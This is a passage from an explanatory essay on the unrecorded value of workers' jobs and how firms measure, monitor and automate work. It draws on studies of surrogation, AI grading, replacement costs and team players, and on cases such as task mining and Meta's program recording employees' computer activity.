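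Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, found the reverse. They hired temporary workers for two days to prepare fundraising letters. Some earned $9 an hour, and others $8 an hour plus 20 cents an envelope. The piece-rate workers produced about as much as those on the flat wage, and their work was better. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that the workers didn't know how closely anyone would check the envelopes, and took the piece rate as a sign that the employer was good at monitoring. They also review several earlier studies in which piece rates did not harm quality. They point out that a researcher with good data on quality is often studying an employer who has it too, and workers there have less reason to neglect quality.

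So the effect is real but far from universal, and it seems to depend on whether workers think anyone could find out. That is bad news for unrecorded work like the support agent's, because an employer can open an envelope to see whether the letter is straight, but nobody can inspect a warning the agent never sent.

Better monitoring may not solve this if it covers only the routine part of the job. Demougin and Helm (2022), in *Overwhelmed by Routine Tasks*, model employees who combine a routine task that the employer can verify with skilled work that it can't. In the model, employees do too much of the routine task, and better monitoring technology makes the imbalance worse.

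### When managers forget what a measure was for

The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model knows that unmeasured work matters and may give up incentive pay to protect it. Many real managers seem to forget that it matters. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, gave the name *surrogation* to treating a measure as if it were the thing it was meant to measure. For example, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction might come to think of the satisfaction score as satisfaction itself.

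Gaming a measure differs from surrogation because an agent who closes tickets without solving the problem knows that the count no longer reflects the goal. A manager who surrogates doesn't know this, and so has no reason to ask about unrecorded work. When comparing the agent with the machine, the manager leaves out U and U′ and treats L as the whole answer.

In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that managers were most prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less prone when it depended on several. A year later, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), by the same researchers, reported that people who had helped choose the strategy were less prone to surrogation. An executive whose bonus depends only on cost per ticket, and who had no part in deciding what the support team was for, would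 be at high risk on both counts. But the experiments were about business strategy, so applying them to decisions about replacing staff is an extrapolation.

People may let a measure stand for the whole job because a number is easier to think about than a goal. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that phrases describing measures produced brain activity more like that for concrete words, while phrases describing strategy produced activity closer to that for abstract words. This is suggestive at best, since similar brain activity doesn't show that concreteness causes the mistake.

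Using several measures should help only if they cover different things. Many companies would add a customer survey to the ticket count, but customers can rate only what they notice right away, according to *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (Whitman School, Syracuse University, 2026). A customer will notice whether the support agent was polite, but will never hear about the warning that stopped the same bug from reaching a thousand other people. If agents spend longer on pleasantries to raise their ratings, the survey could even reduce the time left for unrecorded work.

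### Working for an AI judge

AI makes it much cheaper to grade work that managers used to leave ungraded. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) describes an experiment on how people respond to AI grading, which required grades for thousands of image captions. Grading all of them with AI cost $11.67 plus a day of programming. Three graduate students cost $6,480 and took an average of 54 hours each.

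The experiment took place in November 2024 with GPT-4o, a model now well out of date. Almog and colleagues asked 208 people to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of daily life, and told them to be interesting, effortful and accurate. Half expected ChatGPT to judge their work and half expected a person. A caption earned a dollar if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Because the share of winners was fixed, nobody could gain from a more lenient judge.

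People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote longer ones than people who expected a human judge (an average of 251 characters, compared with 229) and spent less time on them (85 seconds, compared with 94). They also pasted in text more often, for 20.1% of captions compared with 10.4%.

The effect on quality is less clear. Both ChatGPT and the graduate students graded every caption out of nine. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the captions written for an AI judge (6.05 on average, compared with 6.32), but the students gave them slightly higher ones (5.07, compared with 4.97). Almog and colleagues conclude that quality fell once length is taken into account, since longer captions tend to earn better grades. Among the students, an extra 100 characters went with about one extra point, so the 22 extra characters in the captions written for an AI judge should have added about 0.2 points,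 but the average grade rose by only 0.1. After this kind of adjustment for length, those captions were worse by 12% to 20.5% of a standard deviation, depending on how the grading was done.

It is debatable whether an employer should adjust for caption length. Someone who buys a caption gets all of it, and a longer one may be better because it describes more of the picture. People also wrote more because they expected an AI judge, so the adjustment removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. The experiment is better evidence that people changed how they worked than that their work got worse.

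The pasting may matter more for replaceability. It is an imperfect sign of AI use, since people can paste their own notes, but some of the heaviest pasters admitted that software might classify their captions as AI-written. If AI judges lead more workers to submit chatbot output as their own, records will show less and less difference between the staff and the machine, even if the staff could do much better for a judge they cared about impressing. Participants said a high score from a person would please them more, though the difference was modest (4.41 compared with 4.09 on a five-point scale).

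### What machines can do and what people can check

The machine in the worked example had no unrecorded value, but it could also do unrecorded harm. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will become the central problem as machines take on more work, because producing it is getting cheaper much faster than checking it. Their theory gives each task two costs:

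cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience

A programmer can find out within moments whether code compiles, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. Catalini and colleagues' formula includes the whole wait in the cost because somebody remains responsible for an undetected error during that time. Experience reduces this cost because an expert can often tell early how something will turn out.

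A firm automates a task if a machine can do it for less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the task if checking costs less than it is willing to pay. Catalini and colleagues define the *measurability gap* as the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably verify. They expect the gap to widen because computing power keeps growing while machines take over the routine work that teaches experts their trade.

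Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the share of tasks machines can do cheaply and the share people can afford to check can understate the danger. Suppose a job has ten tasks, of which machines can do seven cheaply and people can afford to check six, but only four tasks are in both groups. The gap is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, yet machines can cheaply do three tasks that nobody can afford to check, or 0.3 of the job. The paper calls these three tasks the "runaway risk zone" and the four in both groups the "safe industrial zone".

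A company might end up there with the support machine, which closes 11,000 tickets a year. Suppose that 2% of them end with a wrong answer that costs the company $80 in lost business, and that the machine's $40,000 price doesn't include any checking. The harm comes to $17,600 a year, so U′ is −$17,600 and the machine's full value falls from $26,000 to $8,400, which is less than the agent was worth even under the quota.

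Having a person check every answer before it goes out would cost $11,000, at two minutes per ticket and $30 an hour. If the checker catches every mistake, the machine is then worth $15,000, so the checking is worthwhile. But the company's records would show the machine's contribution falling from $26,000 to $15,000, because they include the checker's wages and leave out the lost business. A manager who trusted the records would cancel the checks. If each check took ten minutes, checking would cost $55,000, and the company really would be better off letting the mistakes through.

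Catalini and colleagues model all this but don't estimate how many tasks fall into each zone. They also say little about checking a sample. A company that can't afford to correct every answer can still use a sample to find out how often the machine is wrong. Checking 500 tickets at ten minutes each would cost $2,500, much less than the $17,600 loss it could uncover.

### Unmeasured work and work beyond the machine

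Catalini and colleagues expect machines to take over any work that metrics can capture, and see the lasting value of human work in what is hard to measure. They are writing about what machines can codify and what people have the resources to verify, whereas an employer's measures cover only what the employer has chosen to count. Plenty of work is missing from those measures merely because nobody thought of including it, so a worker's unrecorded work isn't necessarily safe from automation.

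The support agent's tasks could fall on either side of both boundaries:

| | A machine could do it at a reasonable cost | A machine could not |
|---|---|---|
| **The employer's measures capture it** | Closing a ticket about a forgotten password | Replacing a faulty router at a customer's office, counted as a completed visit |
| **The employer's measures miss it** | Noticing that forty tickets describe the same bug and telling the engineers | Persuading an engineer who trusts the agent to stay late and fix it |

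Replacing a person is safest when every task in the job is like handling a forgotten password. The router visit is unlikely to mislead anyone, because the records show that the company needs to send someone. Mistakes are more likely with the two kinds of work that the measures miss, and each kind calls for a different response.

Software can search tickets for repeated complaints far faster than a person can. Perhaps the machine in the example does no unrecorded work only because nobody asked it to. If another $3,000 a year would let the machine take over $15,000 of the agent's unrecorded work, the machine's full value would be $38,000, or $1,000 more than the agent's before the quota. The $25,000 of unrecorded work was a good reason not to buy the machine as first offered, but only the part that no machine can do cheaply is a lasting reason to keep the agent.

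However, the company can't assign a machine work that it doesn't know the agent does. If it dismisses the agent before asking, it may learn about the bug warnings only when they stop. Asking first would let the company add the warnings to its measures, but it would also show the company what else to have the machine do.

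## How much of a worker's value goes unrecorded?

The $25,000 figure for the support agent's unrecorded work was invented, and real figures are hard to get. Some economists have instead studied what happens to colleagues when a worker dies or someone joins a team. Their results suggest that workers are expensive to replace and that some people raise their colleagues' output. But some recorded work may be worth very little, in which case the employer loses less than the recorded value if the person doing it leaves.

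### Work that keeps other work on track

Sociologists use the term *invisible work* for work that the people in charge don't notice or count. Star and Strauss argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999) that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People see it only through indicators, such as a finished object, and they negotiate over which indicators matter. Nardi's *A Web on the Wind* (1998), the introduction to a special issue that included their paper, summarises how they think work disappears from view. An employer may treat the worker as a non-person, as happens to domestic servants. The work may fade into the background, as much nursing does. Or managers may look only at numbers that stand for the work, as the software company did when it counted tickets.

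Much invisible work is articulation work, which *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work* defines as getting things back on track when something unexpected happens. If the host of a talk forgets to order a projector, for example, somebody has to print a handout in a hurry. Head nurses, secretaries and air traffic controllers do a lot of this work.

For *Operational Failures and Interruptions in Hospital Nursing* (Tucker and Spear, 2006), Tucker followed 11 nurses at six American hospitals through complete shifts and noted what they did minute by minute. In an average eight-hour shift, a nurse ran into 8.4 failures of the hospital's systems, such as missing drugs or broken equipment. An earlier study by Tucker found that nurses spent 42 minutes of each shift dealing with these failures.

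One of the nurses was on the way to give a patient a diuretic when the patient's doctor appeared in the hallway. The nurse asked for the doctor's latest thinking, and the doctor, worried about the patient's kidneys, cancelled the drug. The hospital's records would show the cancelled order, but probably not that the nurse had asked just in time.

Some of this work is valuable only because another part of the organization fails. Tucker and Spear distinguish unavoidable changes in a patient's condition from preventable failures, such as the pharmacy sending half a dose. If the pharmacy became reliable, the hospital would lose nothing when its nurses stopped chasing missing drugs, but if it replaced those nurses without fixing the pharmacy, patients would go without their medication.

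Overlooking this kind of work can also spoil the design of a machine. Nardi describes a study by Michael Muller of operators at US West, an American telephone company. The company's designers had planned a partly automated directory service around a standard call, but Muller found that operators did a lot of skilled work helping callers whose requests were unclear. In response, Muller's team changed how the machine and the operator divided up each call. Customers and operators both preferred the new version to the first prototype, and each enquiry took less time.

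### Tacit knowledge

The nurse in the hallway could easily have explained why it was worth talking to the doctor. Other skills are hard to explain, even for people who have them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell", and gave the example that studying the theory of the motorcar is no substitute for a driver's skill. Such skill is called *tacit knowledge*. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) argues that Polanyi's observation anticipated much of the history of computers in the workplace, since programmers could automate only what somebody could spell out.

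Tacit knowledge can still show up in an employer's measures. An experienced claims handler may sense that a claim is false before being able to say why. If the handler refers the claim to the fraud team, and the company counts referrals that turn out to be right, it records the value of the hunch without understanding it. A hunch that the handler only mentions to a colleague goes unrecorded.

Machines may be able to do work that people can't explain. As Autor noted, they can learn from examples the rules that people follow but can't state. In 2014 Autor still thought that tasks requiring adaptability, common sense or creativity were immensely difficult to automate, but language models have since made that view look too cautious for a good deal of office work.

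### What happens when a worker dies

One way to measure a worker's value is to see what happens after the worker leaves. But people often leave because their firm is doing badly or another is doing well. Jäger and Heining (2022), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, avoided this problem by studying unexpected deaths. In German social security records, they identified 33,786 full-time workers under 65 at small firms (3 to 30 full-time employees) who had died without a hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years. They matched each of these workers with one who had not died, of the same age, sex, education level and pay bracket, at a firm of the same size.

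After a worker died, firms paid the worker's colleagues more, which would not have happened if firms could immediately hire an equally good replacement. The colleagues earned an average of €173 more in the year after the death, a rise of about 0.6%, and were slightly more likely to stay. Over five years, their combined extra pay came to about €3,300, or 13% of the dead worker's annual earnings.

For each worker who died, the firms hired an average of 0.4 extra workers in the first year and another 0.3 over the next two. The total is less than one partly because some of the people who died would have left anyway. The firms were about a third of a worker short on average in the first year, but Jäger and Heining detected no gap in staff numbers after that. Pay stayed higher for longer, which fits the idea that newcomers need time to become as useful as the people they replace.

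The averages combine gains for some colleagues with losses for others. After the death of someone in a highly specialised occupation, colleagues in the same broad line of work earned €322 more in the following year than they otherwise would have, presumably because the firm now needed them more. Colleagues in other lines of work earned €364 less. This suggests that the specialist had made those colleagues more productive, a contribution that a measure of the specialist's own output would have missed. The estimated effect of a manager's death on colleagues in other occupations was similarly negative, but too imprecise to rule out chance.

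Using a model of how firms set pay, Jäger and Heining estimate that replacing one more worker costs 2.3 to 3 times a year's salary, or about 1.3 times if part of the remaining staff's extra pay was for longer hours. In surveys, employers usually report hiring and training costs of about one month's pay. Jäger and Heining think the surveys leave out the extra cost of keeping the remaining staff and the time a newcomer needs to acquire tacit knowledge of the firm.

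These multiples warrant some caution because Jäger and Heining observed only a small rise in pay and derived the large replacement costs by fitting a model to it. They had no suitable data on the firms' revenue or productivity. A high replacement cost also doesn't prove that much of the work was unrecorded. A firm may record every weld a welder makes and still struggle to replace the welder because few others are nearby. In specialised occupations, colleagues' pay rose by €440 where workers in the same occupation were scarce locally and by only €111 where they were common.

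It is also unclear what the results imply for machines. A firm that buys software doesn't have to find a suitable person nearby and can get a second copy almost at once, so replacing a worker with a machine may cost much less than hiring another person. However, a new support agent will probably start warning the engineers about bugs without being asked, while a machine may never do so unless someone sets it up to. A study of human replacements could therefore understate this part of what a firm loses when it automates. The deaths in the study also happened well before language models existed.

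### People who make their teams better

Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, looked more directly for people who improve other people's work. They first tested 255 people individually on three kinds of problem: memorising material, finding the highest value of a complicated function and completing patterns of shapes. The same people then worked on similar problems in 343 randomly chosen teams of three. Each person joined three or four teams, because a single team's result could not have shown which member was responsible. The researchers used the individual scores to predict how well each team would do, and called people whose teams kept beating the prediction "team players".

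A person who was one standard deviation better as a team player raised a team's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of being one standard deviation better at the task itself. Team players did not have higher IQs or more education than others, and they were no more agreeable, conscientious or extraverted on a personality test. They tended to score higher on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes, but the correlation was weak.

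In the memory task, most teams had one member memorise words, another pictures and another stories. People remembered more if their teammates were good at recognising emotions, even though those teammates hadn't seen the same material and couldn't help with the answers. Weidmann and Deming suspect that good team players get others to try harder.

An employer that counted each person's correct answers would credit this improvement to the colleagues. If it then dismissed the team player for having an average score, the colleagues' scores would fall and the records would not show why.

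This was a laboratory study of short, simple tasks, and the effect was less certain when Weidmann and Deming tried a fourth kind of puzzle. Teams with a higher average team-player score did better on it, but the difference could easily have been chance. Teams with at least one outstanding team player also did better, and that difference was harder to attribute to chance. Weidmann and Deming argue that the effect may be larger in real jobs, where people work together for longer. But all the teammates were human, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also try harder alongside a machine.

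### Recorded work that may be worth little

Employers can also overvalue the work they record. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many formal procedures exist because the outside world expects them. Adopting these procedures makes an organisation look legitimate, which helps it attract resources and survive, but the procedures may have little connection with the work people actually do. For example, a charity might write a five-year strategy because donors expect one, and then carry on as before. If a machine wrote the strategy instead, the people the charity helps would notice no difference.

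The strategy still has value to the charity, which might lose its donors without one. A machine may be able to write a strategy that keeps those donors more cheaply, unless they value it as evidence that the staff have thought hard about their work. If donors learn that software writes every charity's strategy, they may stop drawing conclusions from these documents, and charities would then have little reason to produce them.

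In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), the anthropologist David Graeber made the much stronger claim that a large share of jobs are so pointless that even the people who do them can't justify them. His examples included receptionists whom companies employ mainly to look important, and staff who fill in forms so that an organisation can claim to be doing something. Much of the argument about how common such jobs are rested on a 2015 YouGov poll, in which 37% of British workers said that their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world.

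Larger surveys have found far fewer people who think their jobs are useless. *Socially Useless Jobs* (Dur and van Lent, 2019) used answers from more than 100,000 workers in 47 countries. About 8% considered their job useless to society, and another 17% were unsure. *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022) found that about 5% of workers in the European Union in 2015 rarely or never felt they were doing useful work, down from about 8% in 2005.

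The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. Someone who designs adverts for a casino may do very useful work for the casino without feeling that it contributes anything to the world. The YouGov question is therefore a poor guide to replaceability, which depends on whether the work is useful to the employer. The other surveys are also imperfect, since people may be reluctant to admit that their job is useless, or may never see what others do with their work.

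All these surveys also ask about whole jobs. An accountant who spends every Friday on a report that nobody reads may still truthfully say the job is useful. The evidence against Graeber's figures is therefore a good reason to believe that few workers think their whole job is pointless, but it doesn't show how much of the work in useful jobs is pointless.

Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, studied individual tasks instead, asking 202 American workers to rate 171 computer-based tasks for pointlessness, value and several other qualities. The results suggest that AI does not mostly threaten busywork. Workers were more likely to associate creativity, happiness and freedom with the tasks most exposed to AI, and relationships and meeting people in person with the less exposed tasks. However, the researchers judged exposure from patents, which reflect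 what inventors have worked on and may not match what employers will buy. Workers also sometimes enjoy tasks that their employer doesn't need.

### Deciding what to automate and what to drop

An employer comparing a worker with a machine should count the worker's valuable unrecorded work, but should first check whether the recorded work is needed at all. Suppose an analyst spends a day a week on a sales report, at a cost of $15,000 a year, and software could write the same report for $1,000. Automating the report appears to save $14,000 a year, but if nobody uses the report, dropping it could save the full $15,000.

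The extra $1,000 is a minor loss, but automation may also stop the company from discovering that the report is useless. A manager looking for savings might eventually ask who reads a report that costs $15,000 a year, but at $1,000 the company could keep producing it for decades, along with a dozen others that nobody would have commissioned at the old price.

A valuable worker can also produce worthless output. Suppose the analyst phones the branches every week to check their sales figures, and the branch managers mention when a supplier is late or a competitor has cut its prices. The analyst passes this on to the purchasing team, and the company saves $20,000 a year as a result. If the company automates the report and ends the calls, it saves $14,000 and loses $20,000. It would do better to drop the report and keep the calls. But a company that judged the analyst by the report would think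 it had a good reason to let the analyst go, either because software could write the report or because nobody read it.

### Whose account to believe

To find out about the calls, the company would have to ask someone. An analyst whose job is at risk has a reason to exaggerate how important the calls are. But people also leave out valuable work when they describe their jobs. Nardi cites the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who found that artificial intelligence researchers described their work as programming and designing systems, and left out the meetings and conversations that this work depended on.

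Tucker and Spear's hospital study also suggests that workers can understate how many problems they deal with. Besides watching 11 nurses, they surveyed 520 nurses in 48 hospital units, along with the units' managers. For the five most common types of failure, the nurses reported an average of 4.5 per shift, the managers estimated 5.7, and Tucker counted 6.4 while observing. The gap was especially large for problems with doctors' orders, where the nurses reported 0.54 per shift and Tucker counted 1.4. Perhaps many nurses saw chasing orders as a normal part of the job.

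The comparison is rough, because the survey covered different nurses from those Tucker watched and only about a quarter of its recipients replied. Even so, the managers reported more problems than the nurses did, which is striking. But nobody was threatening to replace these nurses, and they might have answered quite differently if their jobs had depended on what they said.

Managers' own interests can affect how they judge the analyst's work. A manager whose bonus depends on cutting costs will be tempted to call it unnecessary, and one whose status depends on the size of the department will be tempted to defend it. The manager who asked for the sales report is unlikely to admit that it was pointless.

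Managers may also not know what the work involves. Nardi reports that in September 1997 an Apple executive visited the company's research library as part of a last attempt to save it from budget cuts. The executive asked, "The engineers should already know all this, shouldn't they?" Apple closed the library. Nardi blames the closure partly on the invisibility of the librarians' work, but gives no figures for what Apple lost, so the executive may have been right that the engineers could manage without the library. The engineers who used it would have been better placed to judge than either the executive or the librarians. Similarly, the purchasing team could tell the company how often it had acted on the analyst's tips.

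## How are records of work collected, and how are they used to automate it?

Employers who doubt what people say about their jobs can record the work instead. The engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor began doing this with a stopwatch at a Philadelphia steelworks in the 1880s, and described his method in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). A manager finds ten or fifteen people who are especially good at a job, writes down and times each movement they make, and combines the quickest movements into a standard routine. The company can then teach the routine to anyone it hires. Taylor openly wanted managers to gather the knowledge that had belonged to the workers. But an observer with a stopwatch could follow only a few people and time only what was visible, so the method suited shovelling better than processing insurance claims. Software can record everyone in an office at once and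 store the records.

### Software as supervisor

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues introduced the term in *Working with Machines* (2015), a study of drivers for the ride-hailing services Uber and Lyft. An app matched drivers with passengers, showed drivers where fares were higher and collected passengers' ratings. A driver whose average rating fell too low could lose access to the app. Drivers used online forums to figure out together how the software worked.

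*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews the research that followed and sorts how employers use such software into six mechanisms. The examples here are hypothetical and set in a customer support centre.

| Purpose | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directing work | Restricting | Agents can offer only the refunds listed on the screen |
| | Recommending | Software suggests a reply to the customer |
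| Evaluating work | Recording | Software stores every chat and times every pause |
| | Rating | Software turns the chats into a score |
| Disciplining workers | Replacing | The company drops agents who score below a cut-off and brings in others |
| | Rewarding | Agents with high scores choose their shifts first |

"Replacing" here means swapping one person for another, but recording and recommending can also lead towards replacement by a machine. A company that has stored thousands of agents' replies can use them to build software that suggests replies, and later perhaps software that sends them.

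### How common it is

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers whether their firms used any of 15 tools, from scheduling software to software that monitors the tone of phone calls. The share who said yes was 90% in the United States, 79% on average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms used ten or more of the tools. Firms in the four European countries used software much more often to give instructions (69%) or monitor work (67%) than to evaluate people (35%).

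Workers report less of it. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, surveyed workers in every member state, 70,316 people in all according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. About 37% of EU workers have their hours monitored automatically, 24% get their schedules from an algorithm and 21% get their tasks from one. Cameras monitor 14% at work, and about as many have their internet use monitored. Most other kinds of monitoring affect a tenth of workers or fewer.

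Part of the gap comes from what each survey counts. If a firm of 100 people uses scheduling software for its 20 warehouse staff, the OECD counts the whole firm as a user, while a survey of workers would show that the software affects one in five. Employees also can't report monitoring they don't know about. Desmarais (2025), writing for Euronews, describes another study for the Commission, which found that a quarter of European workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers used to make. That test is stricter than the OECD's, which a firm meets by owning one of 15 tools, and the OECD attributes its high figures to this broad definition.

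The number of employers that record work matters more for automation than the number that schedule it by computer, because a roster contains almost nothing about how anyone does the job. The Joint Research Centre found that monitoring of computer use, calls and emails was most common in office-based industries such as finance and public administration. Clerical workers were the most likely to be rated by software.

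### Timing a pharmacist, scoring a phone call

Lannie Duong, a pharmacist at a medical clinic, reviewed blood tests and adjusted medication for patients with diabetes, heart disease and other chronic conditions, often with the help of an interpreter. Her employer tracked the number and length of her appointments, and managers told her to spend less time with patients, according to *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. Duong went on medical leave and says her employer then ended her employment. This is her account of a dispute, so it is better evidence of how such monitoring can feel than of whether her appointments were too long.

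The timings could mislead, though. Suppose an appointment takes 20 minutes, or 35 with an interpreter. A pharmacist who needs an interpreter for half of all appointments will average 27.5 minutes, and a colleague who needs one for a tenth of them will average 21.5, even if they are equally quick. A clinic could correct for that by noting which appointments had an interpreter. It would struggle more to measure the benefit of a longer conversation, which may prevent a stroke five years later.

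Still, it is reasonable to measure appointment length. If one patient gets ten more minutes, another has to wait ten minutes longer, and Duong's managers may have been worried about a queue. But the timings showed only how long other patients might be delayed, not whether the extra minutes helped. If she had complied, her appointments would also have become shorter and more alike, which would have made them easier for a machine to match.

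Co-op Legal Services, a British company that advises people on wills and on settling a dead relative's estate, uses an OpenAI system to record calls and assess more than 50 aspects of each one, according to a Guardian investigation recounted by Rose (2026) in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*. Managers get pass and fail marks and use the data to analyse employees' performance. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) adds that the system covers dozens of staff and that the company also uses the data to look for ways to sell more.

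A whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". The company said the system helps managers coach staff and keep standards consistent, supports decisions without making them, and had drawn no formal complaints. It was only a couple of months old at the time, so the lack of complaints is not very reassuring.

Scoring every call does make an agent's evaluation depend much less on luck than the usual practice of having a supervisor listen to a few. Suppose an agent takes 400 calls a month and mishandles 20 of them. A supervisor who samples five calls has about a 77% chance of hearing none of the bad ones. If the sample includes one, the agent will appear to mishandle 20% of calls instead of 5%.

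It could also bring some unrecorded work into the company's measures. A claims handler who calms an angry customer might get credit for it from a system that scores every call for empathy. But the system can score only what people say on the phone, so if a call handler then spends an hour tracking down a widow's missing share certificate, the call's score won't change.

Hidden criteria make such scores harder to trust. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) report that 81.3% of respondents in British telecoms and finance call centres have their voices recorded constantly, typically with software that infers the speaker's mood. Workers said their scores dropped without explanation, and they feared losing marks for their accents. Union representatives said the scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers minded the software less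 where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it.

People who know that software is scoring them may also change how they work, as the caption writers in Almog and colleagues' study did. The recordings a company later uses to automate calls may then show people trying to get high scores from the software.

### Finding routines in a log of clicks

A score may tell a company which calls went well, but it won't tell an engineer how to automate the work. For office jobs, companies can use *task mining*, which means searching records of people's computer use for routines that software could take over. Leno, Polyvyanyy and colleagues set out a version of the procedure in *Robotic Process Mining* (2021). In outline, it goes like this:

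1. A program on each computer logs every click, every copy and paste, and every change to a field, along with the time and the application.
2. Software cuts the log into episodes, each of which should cover one case. It might start a new episode whenever the worker opens an invoice.
3. It compares the episodes and looks for sequences of actions that recur, leaving out stray clicks.
4. It ranks those sequences by how often they occur, how little they vary and how much time automating them would save.

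Suppose an insurer's task-mining software logs a claims handler who is dealing with three repair invoices.

| Time | Program | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Email | Open invoice 1 |
| 09:00:20 | Email | Copy amount |
| 09:00:25 | Claims form | Paste amount |
| 09:00:40 | Claims form | Click "Approve" |
| 09:01:00 | Email | Open invoice 2 |
| 09:01:20 | Email | Copy amount |
| 09:01:25 | Claims form | Paste amount |
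| 09:01:40 | Claims form | Click "Approve" |
| 09:02:00 | Email | Open invoice 3 |
| 09:02:20 | Email | Copy amount |
| 09:02:25 | Claims form | Paste amount |
| 09:09:10 | Claims form | Click "Hold" |

The software would find that in all three cases the handler opened an invoice, copied the amount and pasted it, and that in two of them the handler then clicked "Approve". A simple script could do the copying and pasting.

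The handler read each invoice in the 20 seconds after opening it, but the log has no entry for this. It also has no entry between 09:02:25 and 09:09:10, when the handler recognised the garage from an odd claim the month before and walked across the office to ask a colleague in the fraud team about it. Task-mining software might well class those minutes as idle. A script that followed the most common pattern would approve all three invoices, including the one that the handler held. An engineer who asked why the third case was different would find out about the garage, so the log can be a good place to start a conversation with the handler, but it is dangerous to use it as a substitute for one.

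More logging would not fully solve this. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that learn from watching professionals, acknowledges that many accounts of how an expert thinks will fit any finite set of observations. The handler's third click could reflect a rule against that garage, a rule against large invoices, or a habit of holding every third invoice. A month of logs would rule out the habit, but it might not separate the two rules if the garage always sends large invoices. If the handler's rule is against the garage, software that learned the rule about size would miss the garage's first small invoice.

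Routines can be ranked for automation by the hours each would save per month. This is the number of times the routine occurs in a month, multiplied by how long it takes and by the share of cases that follow the usual pattern.

| Routine | Times a month | Minutes each | Share following the usual pattern | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering an invoice amount | 4,000 | 0.5 | 95% | 32 |
| Answering a complaint | 200 | 30 | 10% | 10 |
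| Changing an address | 300 | 2 | 90% | 9 |

Complaints take the team 100 hours a month, more than twice as long as the other two routines together, but entering amounts ranks well above complaints because the team does it in nearly the same way every time. A company that automates in this order will start with the parts of the job that are easiest to separate, where it probably has least to lose. But a manager who reads the ranking as a description of the job will wrongly think the team spends most of its time entering amounts. Logs also record the order in which people do things, which is missing from the O*NET task lists behind most exposure scores.

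### Training a machine on recordings

A script that repeats clicks may fail when somebody redesigns the claims form, whereas a person would look for the new button. AI agents that operate a computer can cope with much more variation, and one way to train them is on recordings of people at work, without anyone having to find the routines first. Engineers turn a recording into a long series of examples, each pairing what was on the screen with what the person did next. For each screen, the model assigns a probability to every possible action, and training adjusts the model so that the person's actual choice becomes more probable.

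In April 2026 Meta told its employees in the United States that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. US law limits such monitoring much less than European law does. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), an internal memo said that the company's models still performed poorly on tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that staff could help "simply by doing their daily work". A spokesperson said that Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance. The company was also planning to lay off a tenth of its workforce, starting on 20 May.

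Employees could not opt out at first. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, reported that by early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the programme, and Meta had told staff that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Later that month the company paused the whole programme because sensitive data had been visible across the company, according to Washenko (2026) in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that an engineer had found private conversations among the accessible material. By mid-September the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, and the programme was still suspended but not cancelled. Meta said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. It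 had not said whether it ever trained a model on the data.

Some employees feared that they were helping to build their own replacements. The promise about performance reviews doesn't address this, since a company can automate a job without grading the person who does it. But almost anyone at Meta could show a model how to use a dropdown menu, so these recordings probably revealed little of what made a particular engineer valuable. They would matter more when combined with other things an agent had learned, because most office jobs require using menus.

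In a second memo, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents would "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them. He wrote that the agents would improve by learning where people had felt the need to step in. People tend to step in when they know something that the machine has got wrong, so a record of those moments is likely to contain more of what a particular person knows than a month of mouse movements does.

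### What the best agents knew

A model trained to imitate everyone's recordings will learn bad habits along with good ones. A company can reduce this problem by attaching results to the recordings. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that had done this. The company sold business software to small firms, and its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by text chat.

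The company gave some agents an AI tool that read the chat as it happened and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions. The tool used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which its developers trained further on the company's past chats. They labelled each chat with outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it had taken, and marked whether the agent was a top performer. These labels allowed the tool to favour the kinds of reply associated with success.

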